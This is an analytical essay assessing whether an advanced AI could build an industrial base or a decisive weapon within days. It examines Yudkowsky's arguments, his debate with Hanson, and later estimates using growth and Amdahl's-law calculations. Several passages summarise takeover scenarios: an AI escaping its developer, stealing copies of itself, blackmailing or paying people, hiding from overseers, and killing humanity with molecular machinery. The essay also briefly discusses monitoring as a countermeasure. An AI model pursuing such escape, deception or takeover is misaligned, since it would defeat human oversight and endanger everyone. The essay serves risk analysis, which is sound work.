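# Could an advanced AI build infrastructure or weapons in days rather than years?

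## What is claimed, and who has claimed it?

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence disagree about how fast a very capable AI could change the physical world. Factories, power stations and weapons take years to build because people have to extract materials, make tools, test designs and assemble parts, and each step has delays. Some of these writers think a *superintelligence*, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, would avoid most of those delays. They think it could start with only computers and a network connection and control an industrial base or an irresistible weapon within weeks or even days. Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best known of them. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and has argued for versions of this view in print since 2008.

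Speed matters here mainly because it determines how much warning people would have. People who could watch a hostile AI build factories for ten years would have that long to stop it, but if the project took a week, they would have to rely on precautions they had already taken. Many people who expect AI to transform industry don't expect it to happen within a week, and an argument that it will take years can easily be mistaken for an argument that it will take days.

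The *strong claim* is that an advanced AI could complete a civilisation-scale project, such as a new industrial base or a decisive weapon, in days or weeks. The *moderate claim* is that AI could compress decades of technical and industrial change into years.

The moderate claim has many supporters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, estimates that a century of technological progress could happen in a few years once AI can speed up research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, makes a similar prediction in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to solve robotics, bring dramatic leaps in other sciences within years, and set off an *industrial explosion*, in which physical output grows faster and faster as AI-directed machines build more machines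 without human labour. He also thinks superintelligence would probably provide a decisive military advantage, so the prospect can be alarming even to someone who doesn't accept the strong claim.

Other forecasts are harder to classify. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, reports his view that superintelligent systems would be limited by their inability to act directly on the physical world, pour resources into robotics, and create a robot economy in months. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, in a passage that Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes, allows "a year or two" for a vast population of superhuman AI agents to develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light. The technologies she describes are as extravagant as anything Yudkowsky has proposed, but her timetable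 is much longer. It also starts only once the superhuman agents are already at work in large numbers.

### What the strong claim needs

Nobody gets from "very intelligent" to "finished in a week" in one step. The strong claim needs at least these premises:

- Very fast thought: the AI does years of human thinking in hours or days.
- Designs that work after few trials: the AI does not have to build and break dozens of prototypes.
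- Access to physical means: the AI can get people, laboratories or machines to carry out its plans.
- Production that copies itself: the first machines can make more machines, so that output multiplies.
- Completion before people can respond: the project is beyond stopping by the time anyone organises to stop it.

The claim that an AI could think much faster than a person has the best support. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue for it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Jakub Kraus's 2025 review for the website Lawfare, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, they reason that the switches in a computer chip flip far faster than neurons fire, so a machine could in principle think thousands of times faster than a person.

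Having many copies of an AI would add to its speed. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page of the book's online supplement, points out that a company can copy a trained AI onto every computer it has, whereas a human takes decades to raise and train. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that about 200,000 instances of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any one time in August 2025, shortly after its release. They write that an AI population could grow as much in minutes as a human population does in centuries. This holds only while there are idle computers to fill. Once those are full, they acknowledge, more computers arrive "at the speed of industry", which is the speed in dispute.

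The few-trials premise is more contested. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that minds thinking a thousand times faster than humanity would not necessarily develop technology a thousand times faster, since even brilliant reasoners must sometimes wait for results. But they argue that thought can replace much of the waiting. A better reasoner may notice that old observations already contain the answer, find a quicker test, run many rough tests in parallel, or build a device that works whatever the answer is.

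Their main example is general relativity. Einstein completed the theory in 1915, and astronomers did not test it on new data until the eclipse of 1919. Yet careful physicists could already see that it was right, because it explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. They also cite the GPS satellites, whose builders designed the clocks to run with or without Einstein's correction so that they didn't have to settle the matter first.

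These are good examples of inference from little data, but it is less clear how far they carry over to building things. General relativity is a compact theory that a handful of precise observations could confirm, but a new kind of factory depends on very many small facts about materials, wear, contamination and tolerances, and possibly nobody has recorded them.

*Contra EY*, an online essay replying to Yudkowsky, appeals to history instead. The Wright brothers needed 4 years to build a working prototype, and another 23 passed before anyone mass-produced an aeroplane. For messenger RNA vaccines, mass manufacture came 36 years after the first synthesis. This evidence is also weaker than it looks, because these periods include years when hardly anyone was working on the problem or funding it. They don't show how quickly a determined and well-funded effort could have finished. Kraus takes a position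 between the two. He accepts that the methods Yudkowsky and Soares list could yield very large speed-ups, but doubts that inventing microscopic self-replicating factories would be easy, especially for an AI only moderately better than people.

It is easy to accept that an AI could gain some access to physical means. *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (AI Frontiers, 2025) relates the book's argument that an AI could earn or steal money, pay or blackmail people, and eventually take control of machinery and robots. The main real example given is a language model that asked its followers on the social network X for funds and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. The strong claim, that an AI could build infrastructure or weapons in days, requires access to means that work faster than people and firms. People need sleep, and firms wait for deliveries and have other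 customers, so a project that must be finished in a week cannot depend on them for long.

That is why the argument relies on *self-replicating production*, a set of machines that together can make all the machines in the set. Even a very good ordinary factory produces goods at a steady rate, but the rate rises when the machines also make more machines.

The last premise is that the AI finishes before people can respond. This could be true because the AI works fast, or because nobody notices it and it can take its time. The strong claim relies on speed, and Kraus objects that each obstacle the AI faces also gives people a chance to catch it. Tighter security at AI companies would make it harder for a system to steal a copy of itself. People could use cheap language models to check a more powerful system's outputs and messages for signs of malice. If a plan has many stages that must succeed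 in secret, spending fewer days on each leaves less time for discovery, which is part of why the timetable matters so much.

The moderate claim does not depend on most of this. It could hold even if trials take months, suppliers at first deliver on their usual terms, robots double in number only once a year, and everyone can see what is happening. Evidence that AI greatly speeds up research therefore bears directly on the moderate claim, but on only part of the strong one.

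### How many doublings?

The *doubling time* of a growing quantity, such as a stock of self-copying robots, is the time it takes to become twice as large. Growing from N₀ to N takes log₂(N/N₀) doublings. If the doubling time stays constant, the total time is that number multiplied by the doubling time.

Growing from a thousand robots to a billion is a million-fold increase, which takes about 20 doublings. That would take 20 years at one doubling a year, 20 weeks at one a week, and two months at one every three days. Even with a doubling time of days, then, growth on this scale would take weeks or months. To reach a billion within a week, the number of robots would have to double roughly every eight hours, as would the capacity of whatever mines, smelters and chip plants supply their parts.

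The number of doublings needed also depends on the starting point. An AI that begins with a million robots needs only 10 doublings to reach a billion, which is one reason Kokotajlo's forecast begins with existing car factories. A process that begins with a microgram of working machinery needs about 40 to reach a tonne. Forty doublings can still be quick if each takes minutes or hours, which is why very small machines appeal to people who defend the strong claim, though this doesn't show that such machines are possible.

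Exponential growth also looks unimpressive for most of its course. After 10 of the 20 doublings there are about a million robots, a thousandth of the goal, and the final doubling supplies half the total. If the number of robots doubles every year, people have years to notice and argue about what is happening, but if it doubles every week, a programme that still looks modest one month dominates the world's industry the next.

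The rule covers only the copying. Before the first doubling, the AI has to design a complete set of machines and get one working set built. That first set has its own *lead time*, the delay between starting to make a thing and being able to use it. If the whole project is to take a week, that week has to include the design work and this lead time as well as the copying.

### The argument from 2008 to 2025

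The claim that an advanced AI could gain the means to build such things in about a week goes back to Yudkowsky (2008), a chapter in the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In its central scenario, an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person starts with little more than knowledge and a network connection and obtains molecular manufacturing, a proposed way of building products by precisely controlling the placement of atoms or molecules. Yudkowsky estimates that this would take "on the order of a week" once the AI can solve the scientific problem on which the route depends. At the AI's speed, a week would be equivalent to about 19,000 years of human thinking.

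The chapter's more lasting contribution is a term for the AI's goal, *rapid infrastructure*, which Yudkowsky defines as "means of manipulating the external world on a large scale in fast time". Molecular manufacturing qualifies, he argues, because its basic operations are quick and because atoms are a ready supply of identical, precise parts from which the machinery can copy itself. Other technologies might qualify too. Once the AI has rapid infrastructure of any kind, later events happen at the AI's speed rather than at human speed. The future then depends mainly on the character of whichever mind crosses the threshold first, which he calls a first-mover effect.

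Yudkowsky hedged all this more than later retellings suggest. He described the scenario as strictly something he himself was thinking of, and wrote that he could not calculate the likelihood of sharp jumps in machine intelligence from any confirmed theory, though he thought them the most probable course. He also wrote that assuming an AI has absolute power is a "conservative engineering assumption". If an AI would hurt people given magical abilities, he argued, its design is wrong, whatever abilities it turns out to have. Engineers make a similar assumption when they load a bridge far beyond any traffic it will carry. The assumption can serve as a stress test without evidence that an AI will have such power, but predicting that an AI would take about a week requires evidence.

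In 2013 Yudkowsky published a long technical report on how an AI's intelligence might grow through its own improvements. In *New report*, the notice announcing it, he said he hoped economists would take up the subject, and specified that he meant the growth of cognitive ability, not "technological acceleration". The two subjects are still treated separately. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, complains in its 2026 essay that people have thought hard about how good AIs might become but barely at all about how hard it would be for them to develop particular technologies.

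In 2022, Yudkowsky returned to the question of what an AI could physically build in "AGI Ruin", a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence will kill everyone. He argues in the second item that a sufficiently powerful mind with any moderately good channel of influence on the world "will not find it difficult" to reach overwhelming capabilities that no longer depend on human infrastructure. This time he describes a hidden AI that acquires molecular machinery and kills all of humanity at once.

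This passage gives no figure for how long the AI would need, though readers often take it for a statement of the strong claim, and it probably expresses the same picture as the 2008 chapter. The detail about everyone falling dead within the same second describes the attack, which could be instantaneous even after years of preparation. The deadlines elsewhere in the list concern how soon rival developers would build an equally dangerous AI, and they run from six months to three years. An AI that had to act before its rivals appeared could meet those deadlines while working far more slowly than the strong claim describes.

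The 2025 book is less specific about timing. According to its online resources, the sixth chapter, "We'd Lose", answers the question of whether a superintelligence would need a long time to develop a decisive technological advantage. Kraus describes the chapter's answer for biochemistry. The AI would run advanced simulations, extract every bit of information from existing data, over-engineer its products so that they work despite remaining uncertainty, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the resulting conflict to a cavalry regiment of 1825 meeting a modern army.

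Three chapters then tell the story of an AI called Sable, which escapes its developer, weakens humanity and later acquires its own self-replicating machinery. One phase, a plague, lasts for years. The most detailed scenario Yudkowsky and Soares have published therefore takes longer than the strong claim allows, although its later stages may move very fast. The book's thesis does not depend on that speed. AI Frontiers reports that Yudkowsky and Soares think even an AI on the level of a "moderately genius human" would win, because it could copy itself, coordinate and work without rest.

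### One route as a lower bound

In 2022 Yudkowsky called his scenario a "lower-bound model", meaning a minimum estimate of what a superintelligence could do. He argues that if humans can already see one feasible route to overwhelming power, a superintelligence can take that route or find a better one, so it would have at least as much power as that route provides. He chose molecular manufacturing as his example because, he says, detailed analysis already exists of what such machinery could do at a minimum.

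The form is sound, provided the example is real. The proof fails if the 7 is not in the set, and a scenario is in the set only if every one of its steps would work. If a route has five steps and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of working, the whole route has a chance of about 33 per cent. Specific details make a scenario feel more convincing than a bare assertion, but each one makes it less likely. *For FAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong that asks whether molecular nanotechnology is the best example for advocates of friendly AI to use, makes a related complaint: seeing "all the physics swept under the rug" set off the writer's every alarm for crackpot science.

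Yudkowsky had already answered this in his 2008 chapter, arguing that if one path is closed, the AI will pick another, much as an intruder in a computer network combines several small weaknesses to gain full control. On this view, refuting one scenario does not refute the conclusion. Defenders can add that people only know about molecular manufacturing because someone happened to propose it, and that a superintelligence might use something nobody has proposed yet. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with chess. Nobody can predict which moves Stockfish, a strong chess program, will play against an amateur, but anyone can predict that it will win. They call the first prediction a hard call and the second an easy call.

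The strength of the reply depends on what the routes have in common. Every fast route requires designs that work after few trials and some way to act on matter faster than human industry does. If the routes were independent, many unlikely ones would add up to a likely outcome, but these shared requirements limit the total. For illustration, if the chance that the requirements hold is one half, and each route then has a separate one in ten chance of working, twenty routes bring the total to about 44 per cent, and no number of additional routes can take it past 50. A critic of the argument from many routes should therefore attack the shared requirements, and a defender should support them rather than add more scenarios.

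The chess comparison gives good reason to expect the stronger player to win, but no indication of how long winning would take. Chess players also start with the same pieces, whereas a newly trained AI would start with no factories and humanity with all of them.

This is a general weakness in using the lower-bound form for the strong claim. Showing that a route exists puts a floor under what a superintelligence could eventually do. To conclude that it could do so in a week, one also needs a ceiling on the time each step takes, and a sketch of a route does not provide one. The history of what Epoch AI calls exploratory engineering, the working-out of a technology from known physics before anyone can build it, has clear successes. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, and he was right, 41 years before a rocket reached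 space. Arthur C. Clarke was about 19 years ahead with communications satellites. Both had found a true lower bound on what was possible, and neither calculation could have told anyone when the thing would arrive. (Epoch AI admits to having picked successes, and the failures might make a longer list.)

Epoch AI's own proposal is a more careful lower bound that includes time. It involves defining a technology exactly, stating how many AI workers there are, how fast they work and what machines they have, and then estimating how long they would take to build it. If a billion AIs no better than top human experts could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion smarter ones could too, and reaching that conclusion doesn't require imagining how a superintelligence thinks. If the expert-level AIs could not, the exercise shows which extra ability the fast scenarios rely on.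 Epoch AI knows of only one public attempt, Damon Binder's analysis of energy production after the arrival of human-level AI.

### Could one project outpace everyone else?

The strong claim also assumes that one AI, or one project, builds its own industrial base while the rest of the world stands more or less still. Yudkowsky debated this with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI's very rapid self-improvement. Yudkowsky used "fast" to mean weeks or hours, and he expected the result to include technical advances that would take humans decades. Hanson, who has himself forecast dramatic accelerations in economic growth, mostly disputed that the gains would stay with one AI or project.

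Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep its improvements private, use each generation of tools to make the next, and reveal itself only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. Tools improve other tools all the time, but the bursts of improvement usually fade. By his count, only three in human history had a large and lasting effect on the growth rate of the world economy.

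Hanson then offered a real candidate, Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools and assembled a skilled team to build them. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Despite this excellent head start, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools never seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped much, because a good tool needs a few large insights and also thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate across a big community of makers and users. If the same is true of an AI's tools, an isolated project cuts itself off from most of what would drive its progress.

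Yudkowsky asked in reply how Engelbart's case differed from the two times a takeover of the world had succeeded. Judging by the debate's later chapters, he meant the origin of life and the arrival of human brains, not farming or industry. Hanson answered with a list of conditions that decide how far the winner of a contest pulls ahead. Two of them bear directly on the strong claim. The first is interdependence between firms. When firms need inputs from each other, part of the winner's gain goes to its suppliers, which keeps the gap smaller. The second is leakage of information, which lets competitors copy whatever works. Hanson observed that early life wiped out every trace of its rivals, whereas the gains from farming and industry spread much more evenly. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily in the later cases.

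Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added some of his own, above all "recursivity", the speed with which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of improvement. He thought that recursivity, together with the advantage that earlier wins give in later rounds, explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. Engelbart's tools helped his team to work but did not improve their brains, whereas an AI that improves its own intelligence becomes better at making further improvements. He also argued that AIs can share a design but not a computer, so an AI that seizes poorly defended machines across the internet can keep other AIs off them. Hanson was not persuaded that AIs had more cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools.

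Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing chiefly about software and skill, where Yudkowsky's distinction is a serious one because no human team has been able to redesign its own members. Hanson's point about interdependence applies most strongly to physical production. A project that buys chips, metals and electricity from the rest of the economy can grow no faster than its suppliers deliver, unless it finds a way to do without them. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to "piggyback on human infrastructure" until it develops something better. It would use existing robots to build more efficient robot factories until it no longer needed people. They do not say how long that would take. The strong claim requires the dependent phase and all the growth that follows it to fit into a few weeks.

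## How much does faster thinking shorten a physical project?

The largest number in the case for the strong claim is how much faster than a human an AI might think. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so a mind running a million times faster than a human one would live through a subjective year in about 31 seconds. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes a passage on such speeds from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom writes that a mind running at ten thousand times human speed could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in half a day. At a million times human speed, he writes, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

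Bostrom also imagines the mind running at ten thousand times human speed watching a friend drop a teacup, which drifts towards the carpet over several hours. (A fall from table height takes about 0.4 seconds, which would be closer to one hour for this mind.) The mind can think about the cup throughout the fall, but it can't see how the cup breaks until it lands. At a million times human speed, waiting for a robot arm to make a one-second movement would take eleven and a half subjective days, and waiting for an overnight chemical reaction would take more than a thousand subjective years.

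Processors are still about five orders of magnitude slower than the hard physical limits on switching speed allow, according to Sandberg's review of the physics, *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018). Communication has much less room to improve, because signals already travel at or near the speed of light. Light covers about a foot in a nanosecond, so a very fast mind has to be small to keep its parts synchronized. Sensors are limited too, because the more often a camera samples a scene, the less light each sample catches, until noise hides the signal. Sandberg concludes that fast computation benefits small systems in intense environments more than large systems dealing with weak, uncertain signals, which favors microscopic machinery over a steelworks.

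Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, assumes much lower speeds in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The "powerful AI" he describes is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and runs at 10 to 100 times human speed, which he says is roughly how fast language models already read and write. He kept the same definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. At 100 times human speed, each copy of the AI would do just under two years of thinking in a week, compared with about 19,000 years for the AI in Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario.

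Running many copies of the AI makes up for some of this. Amodei expects that the computers used to train such an AI could run millions of instances of it. At 100 times human speed, a million copies would do nearly two million person-years of thinking in a week. But more thinkers don't always finish much sooner. *Superintelligence 5*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. One person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times faster, but ten people searching at normal speed would find it only a bit faster than one of them alone.

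In Sandberg's example, one processor needs about a million steps to add a million numbers. Half a million processors can do it in 20 rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. Each round needs the answers from the one before, so the rounds can't all happen at once. The longest chain of steps that have to happen in order is called the *critical path*, and adding workers can't make a job shorter than that. A project's critical path usually includes both thinking and physical work, and a faster mind speeds up only the thinking.

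### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists have a formula for this situation, which they use to estimate how much a program gains from extra processors. Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Here S is the speed-up of the whole job, p is the fraction of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and k is the factor by which that part speeds up. However large k becomes, S never exceeds 1/(1 − p).

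Suppose a project takes 1,000 days, with 900 spent on thinking and coordination and 100 on physical work. If the thinking and coordination go a thousand times faster, they take 0.9 days. The physical work still takes 100 days, so the whole project takes about 101 days, a little under ten times faster than before. Making the thinking and coordination a million times faster instead would save less than one more day. With the thousandfold speed-up, finishing in five days would require doing the physical work in 4.1 days, about 24 times faster.

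The result depends heavily on p, and the 90 per cent here is only an illustration. The same calculation for other shares gives:

| Share of the 1,000 days that is thinking | Duration if thinking goes 1,000 times faster | Further speed-up of the physical part needed to finish in five days |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500.5 days | 111-fold |
| 90% | 100.9 days | 24-fold |
| 99% | 11.0 days | 2.5-fold |
| 99.9% | 2.0 days | none |

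An advanced AI could finish a large project in days rather than years only if thinking takes up almost all of the project's time, or if the AI could also make the physical part many times shorter.

The formula leaves out human response times and overlap between stages. Coordination speeds up a thousandfold only if AIs are at both ends of the conversation. If 50 of the 900 days are spent waiting for people who answer at their usual pace, the project takes 151 days rather than 101. In real projects, builders can also lay foundations while engineers are still drawing the roof, so the time saved depends on each activity's share of the critical path, which may differ a good deal from its share of the working hours.

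The formula also assumes that more of one kind of work can't make up for less of another. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, relaxes this assumption for AI research. In that model, AI can do a share α of the research tasks, and human researchers move to the rest. Even unlimited AI labour then multiplies research output by at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)), where σ measures how easily tasks can substitute for each other. If σ is zero, this is Amdahl's ceiling. When AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, that ceiling is ten, but it rises to about 370 with the value of σ Tadepalli uses, 0.61.

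That limit is much more generous, but it suits software research better than construction. Researchers can switch to tasks the AI can't do, whereas reassigning idle engineers doesn't make concrete cure faster. The model also describes the rate of results, which can be high even when the first result takes a long time.

Amdahl's law treats the physical part of a project as fixed, but a better designer might find a plan that needs less of it. This is the law's most important omission for the strong claim. Suppose a project consists of n rounds, each with thinking that takes time t followed by a test that takes time e. If the thinking is k times faster, the total is n × (t/k + e). As k grows, t/k becomes negligible and the total approaches n × e. A five-day project then has room for at most five rounds if each test takes a day, and for none if each takes a month. From there, only *better* thinking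 can help, by reducing the number of rounds or inventing a quicker test. Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about how far it can do so.

### Can thought replace experiment?

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) makes a case for the power of thought. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and people as clever as Einstein are common. The stars begin to flicker in a pattern, which gives people about four million bits of data over a month and a half. They work out that the bits form a picture of a world with different physics from ours. A second picture arrives ten years later and shows them how objects in that world move, and the later pictures hold few surprises. Humanity is living in a simulation run by much slower and rather dim beings, and the humans eventually get the better of them in a contact that lasts only three days for the senders.

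Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. A superintelligence watching through a webcam, he writes, would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, perhaps not as the leading theory but "still a hypothesis under direct consideration". He accepts that limited data limits what anyone can learn, since one bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But that limit is very high. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility from a million, and a single photograph can contain millions of bits.

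A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that most of those bits are useless. Successive frames of a falling apple are nearly the same, so after the first few, each new frame adds very little. The pull of one apple on another, which would reveal Newton's law, is far too weak to see. Two apples half a metre apart would move each other about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error), and a light breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a special balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts to measure such a force in the laboratory. He had to isolate one variable, which chance footage rarely does.

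titotal also set a trap for the reader. The essay includes a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass and invites people to deduce general relativity from them, then reveals that both are computer graphics. Neither program had any gravity of the relevant kind in it.

Some of this is unfair to Yudkowsky. titotal points out that the apples might be falling because the camera is in an accelerating spaceship, and treats this as a rival to the true explanation. But Einstein's route to general relativity started from the fact that gravity and acceleration feel the same from inside. A very good physicist could get that hint from apples that fall side by side, and Yudkowsky claimed only that the theory would be on the list. Still, an engineer can't work out what to build from a long list of possible theories. Somebody has to find out which one is true, and titotal is right that this often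 takes an instrument made for the purpose.

The ending of the story is also weaker evidence about speed than it looks. Three days for the senders are half a billion years for the humans, so the humans are thinking about 60 billion times faster. If they were thinking a million times faster, three days would give them about 8,200 years. By then the humans have also read the senders' physics papers, so they are using results from experiments that someone else spent time running. Yudkowsky himself says that his theoretical ideal, a reasoner that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity, needs infinite computing power.

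The story does make it plausible that old data contain discoveries nobody has made yet. It should be possible to test this. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose giving an AI only what people knew before a historical breakthrough and seeing whether it makes the breakthrough itself. A pass would be impressive, but it would provide little evidence about problems for which the necessary measurements don't exist, because the test can only use breakthroughs for which those measurements had already been made.

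Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, takes the opposite view from Yudkowsky. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he criticizes the belief that a clever enough mind can solve problems by thought alone, which he calls "thinkism". He says people who expect an instant transformation confuse intelligence with work. He argues that no AI could read about every past nuclear fission experiment and produce a working fusion reactor a day later, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things take at least days, and often years, because processes in cells take time. Simulations can run faster, but somebody has to check them against the real thing.

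Kelly is probably right about the instant version. But he mostly asserts, rather than shows, that thought can't solve these problems, and one of his own examples now counts against him. He mocks people for expecting an AI to crack protein folding, the problem of working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, has since predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, write that this is in some ways equivalent to millions of researcher-years of laboratory work. Computation replaced experiment on an enormous scale here, but only after experimenters had spent decades measuring the shapes that AlphaFold learned from.

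Kelly's conclusion that people can relax doesn't follow from his argument. If each experiment takes days and a project needs twenty of them in a row, the project takes weeks or months. That is slower than overnight, but most people would still find it alarmingly fast. Kelly never estimates how many rounds of experiments a project would need, and without that number his argument can rule out a transformation overnight but not one within a year.

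### What limits the returns to intelligence?

Amodei tries to be more specific. He rejects both the idea that superhuman AI would transform the world in seconds or days and the idea that it would add very little. He borrows a notion from economics, the marginal return to an input. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and a laboratory that is waiting for its cells to grow may gain little from more intelligence. Amodei lists five things that could hold back an AI in this way:

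- The speed of the outside world: cells, hardware and people respond at their own pace, and experiments often have to follow one another.
- Missing data: particle physicists have plenty of theories, but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity: some systems are chaotic, so small errors grow until prediction fails.
- Constraints from humans: laws, clinical trials, habits and governments slow things down.
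- Physical laws: nothing travels faster than light, for example, and computing takes a minimum of energy.

The human constraints count less than the others against the strong claim, because a hostile AI wouldn't wait for a planning permit or a drug trial. Amodei assumes an AI that obeys the law, since he is writing about how AI could do good. A hostile AI would have to hide from people or defeat them, which could also slow it down, but his essay doesn't show by how much.

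Chaos severely limits prediction. If errors in a forecast double every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about ten days. This limit matters less for construction than for long-range weather forecasting, because engineers rarely need to predict a chaotic system in detail. They can't forecast every gust of wind, for example, but they can build a bridge strong enough for any gust they expect. Physical law also sets absolute limits, but most of them are far beyond what current technology reaches.

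The remaining factors are the speed of the outside world (e in the formula above) and the need for data (n). Amodei doesn't think either is fixed for good. An AI might develop a laboratory test that replaces a slow animal experiment, or help build the bigger particle accelerator that physicists lack. He expects factors other than intelligence to limit progress heavily at first, and less as AI finds ways round them. This is reasonable, but finding a way round an obstacle is also a project with its own physical part, just as a new accelerator must be built before it can speed up physics.

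### How much could research speed up?

Amodei estimates that powerful AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He believes that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new technique for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks more talent could make these discoveries ten times as frequent, partly because the same few researchers tend to make them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used to edit genes. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AIs could work on many at once.

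Amodei calls the estimate a guess. It assumes millions of AIs that can order materials, direct experiments and control laboratory robots. It also assumes that we can judge in hindsight how early a discovery could have come, which is risky because discoveries nearly always look more obvious afterwards.

He is very sceptical of a century of progress in one year, because too many things would have to work the first time, including animal experiments and the design of new equipment. Yet he is open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, an average of 100 to 200 years of progress per year. These views are consistent if the main obstacle is a delay at the start. Experiments and hardware take time, and some rounds of work are unavoidable, but much can happen in parallel once those are over. This weakens the strong claim, because a project limited to a week would have to finish before most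 of those delays had passed.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse reach a similar figure by a different method, starting from growth in research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. They estimate that AI research effort was growing at least 25-fold a year in early 2025, because the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold each year while the stock of computers for running models grew 2.5-fold. Once AI effort matches human effort, total effort should rise sharply.

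The model also accounts for diminishing returns, because ideas get harder to find as a field advances and researchers working in parallel often duplicate each other's work. Making a century of progress in a decade then takes about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade, rather than ten times. But even in the conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, which multiplies it about ten million times over the decade, enough for more than 300 years of progress.

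This first version of the model treats research as pure thought, as the paper acknowledges. To allow for experiments and equipment, the paper supposes that research effort must grow ten times as much, and its projections still easily exceed that requirement. For anyone interested in factories, this is the weakest step, because if the obstacle is a wait that thought can't shorten, no amount of extra thinking will compensate for it. The paper replies that AIs could learn more from old data, use simulations and design much better experiments, all of which could reduce the number of rounds of experiments needed. But its estimate is also an average over all fields. The paper points out that a century of progress could come mainly from mathematics, computer science and other areas that need few experiments, even if medicine stood still. Building a new industrial base requires progress in the particular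 fields the project depends on.

AI research itself might accelerate without more computers or people, as AIs improve the software that runs them. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of a self-sustaining loop at about even, and Tadepalli finds one in 49 per cent of simulations. Whether this happens matters a lot for how soon very fast and capable AIs arrive, but much less for how long a factory would then take to build, since in the 1,000-day example almost all the gain comes from the first thousandfold increase in thinking speed.

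Under both estimates, research would go about ten times faster, or perhaps thirty times faster or more. Finishing a ten-year project in a week would require speeding up the whole project, including construction, more than 500-fold. Past crash programmes are a better guide than research forecasts to how much urgency and money can shorten the physical work.

### Mathematics and software in 2026

MacAskill and Moorhouse predicted in 2025 that progress would speed up most in fields that advance by reasoning, such as mathematics and computer science. Results from October 2026 support this. Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that on 6 October OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company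 had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

On 18 October, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem open since 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day there was a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI published both versions on 26 October and described the work in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

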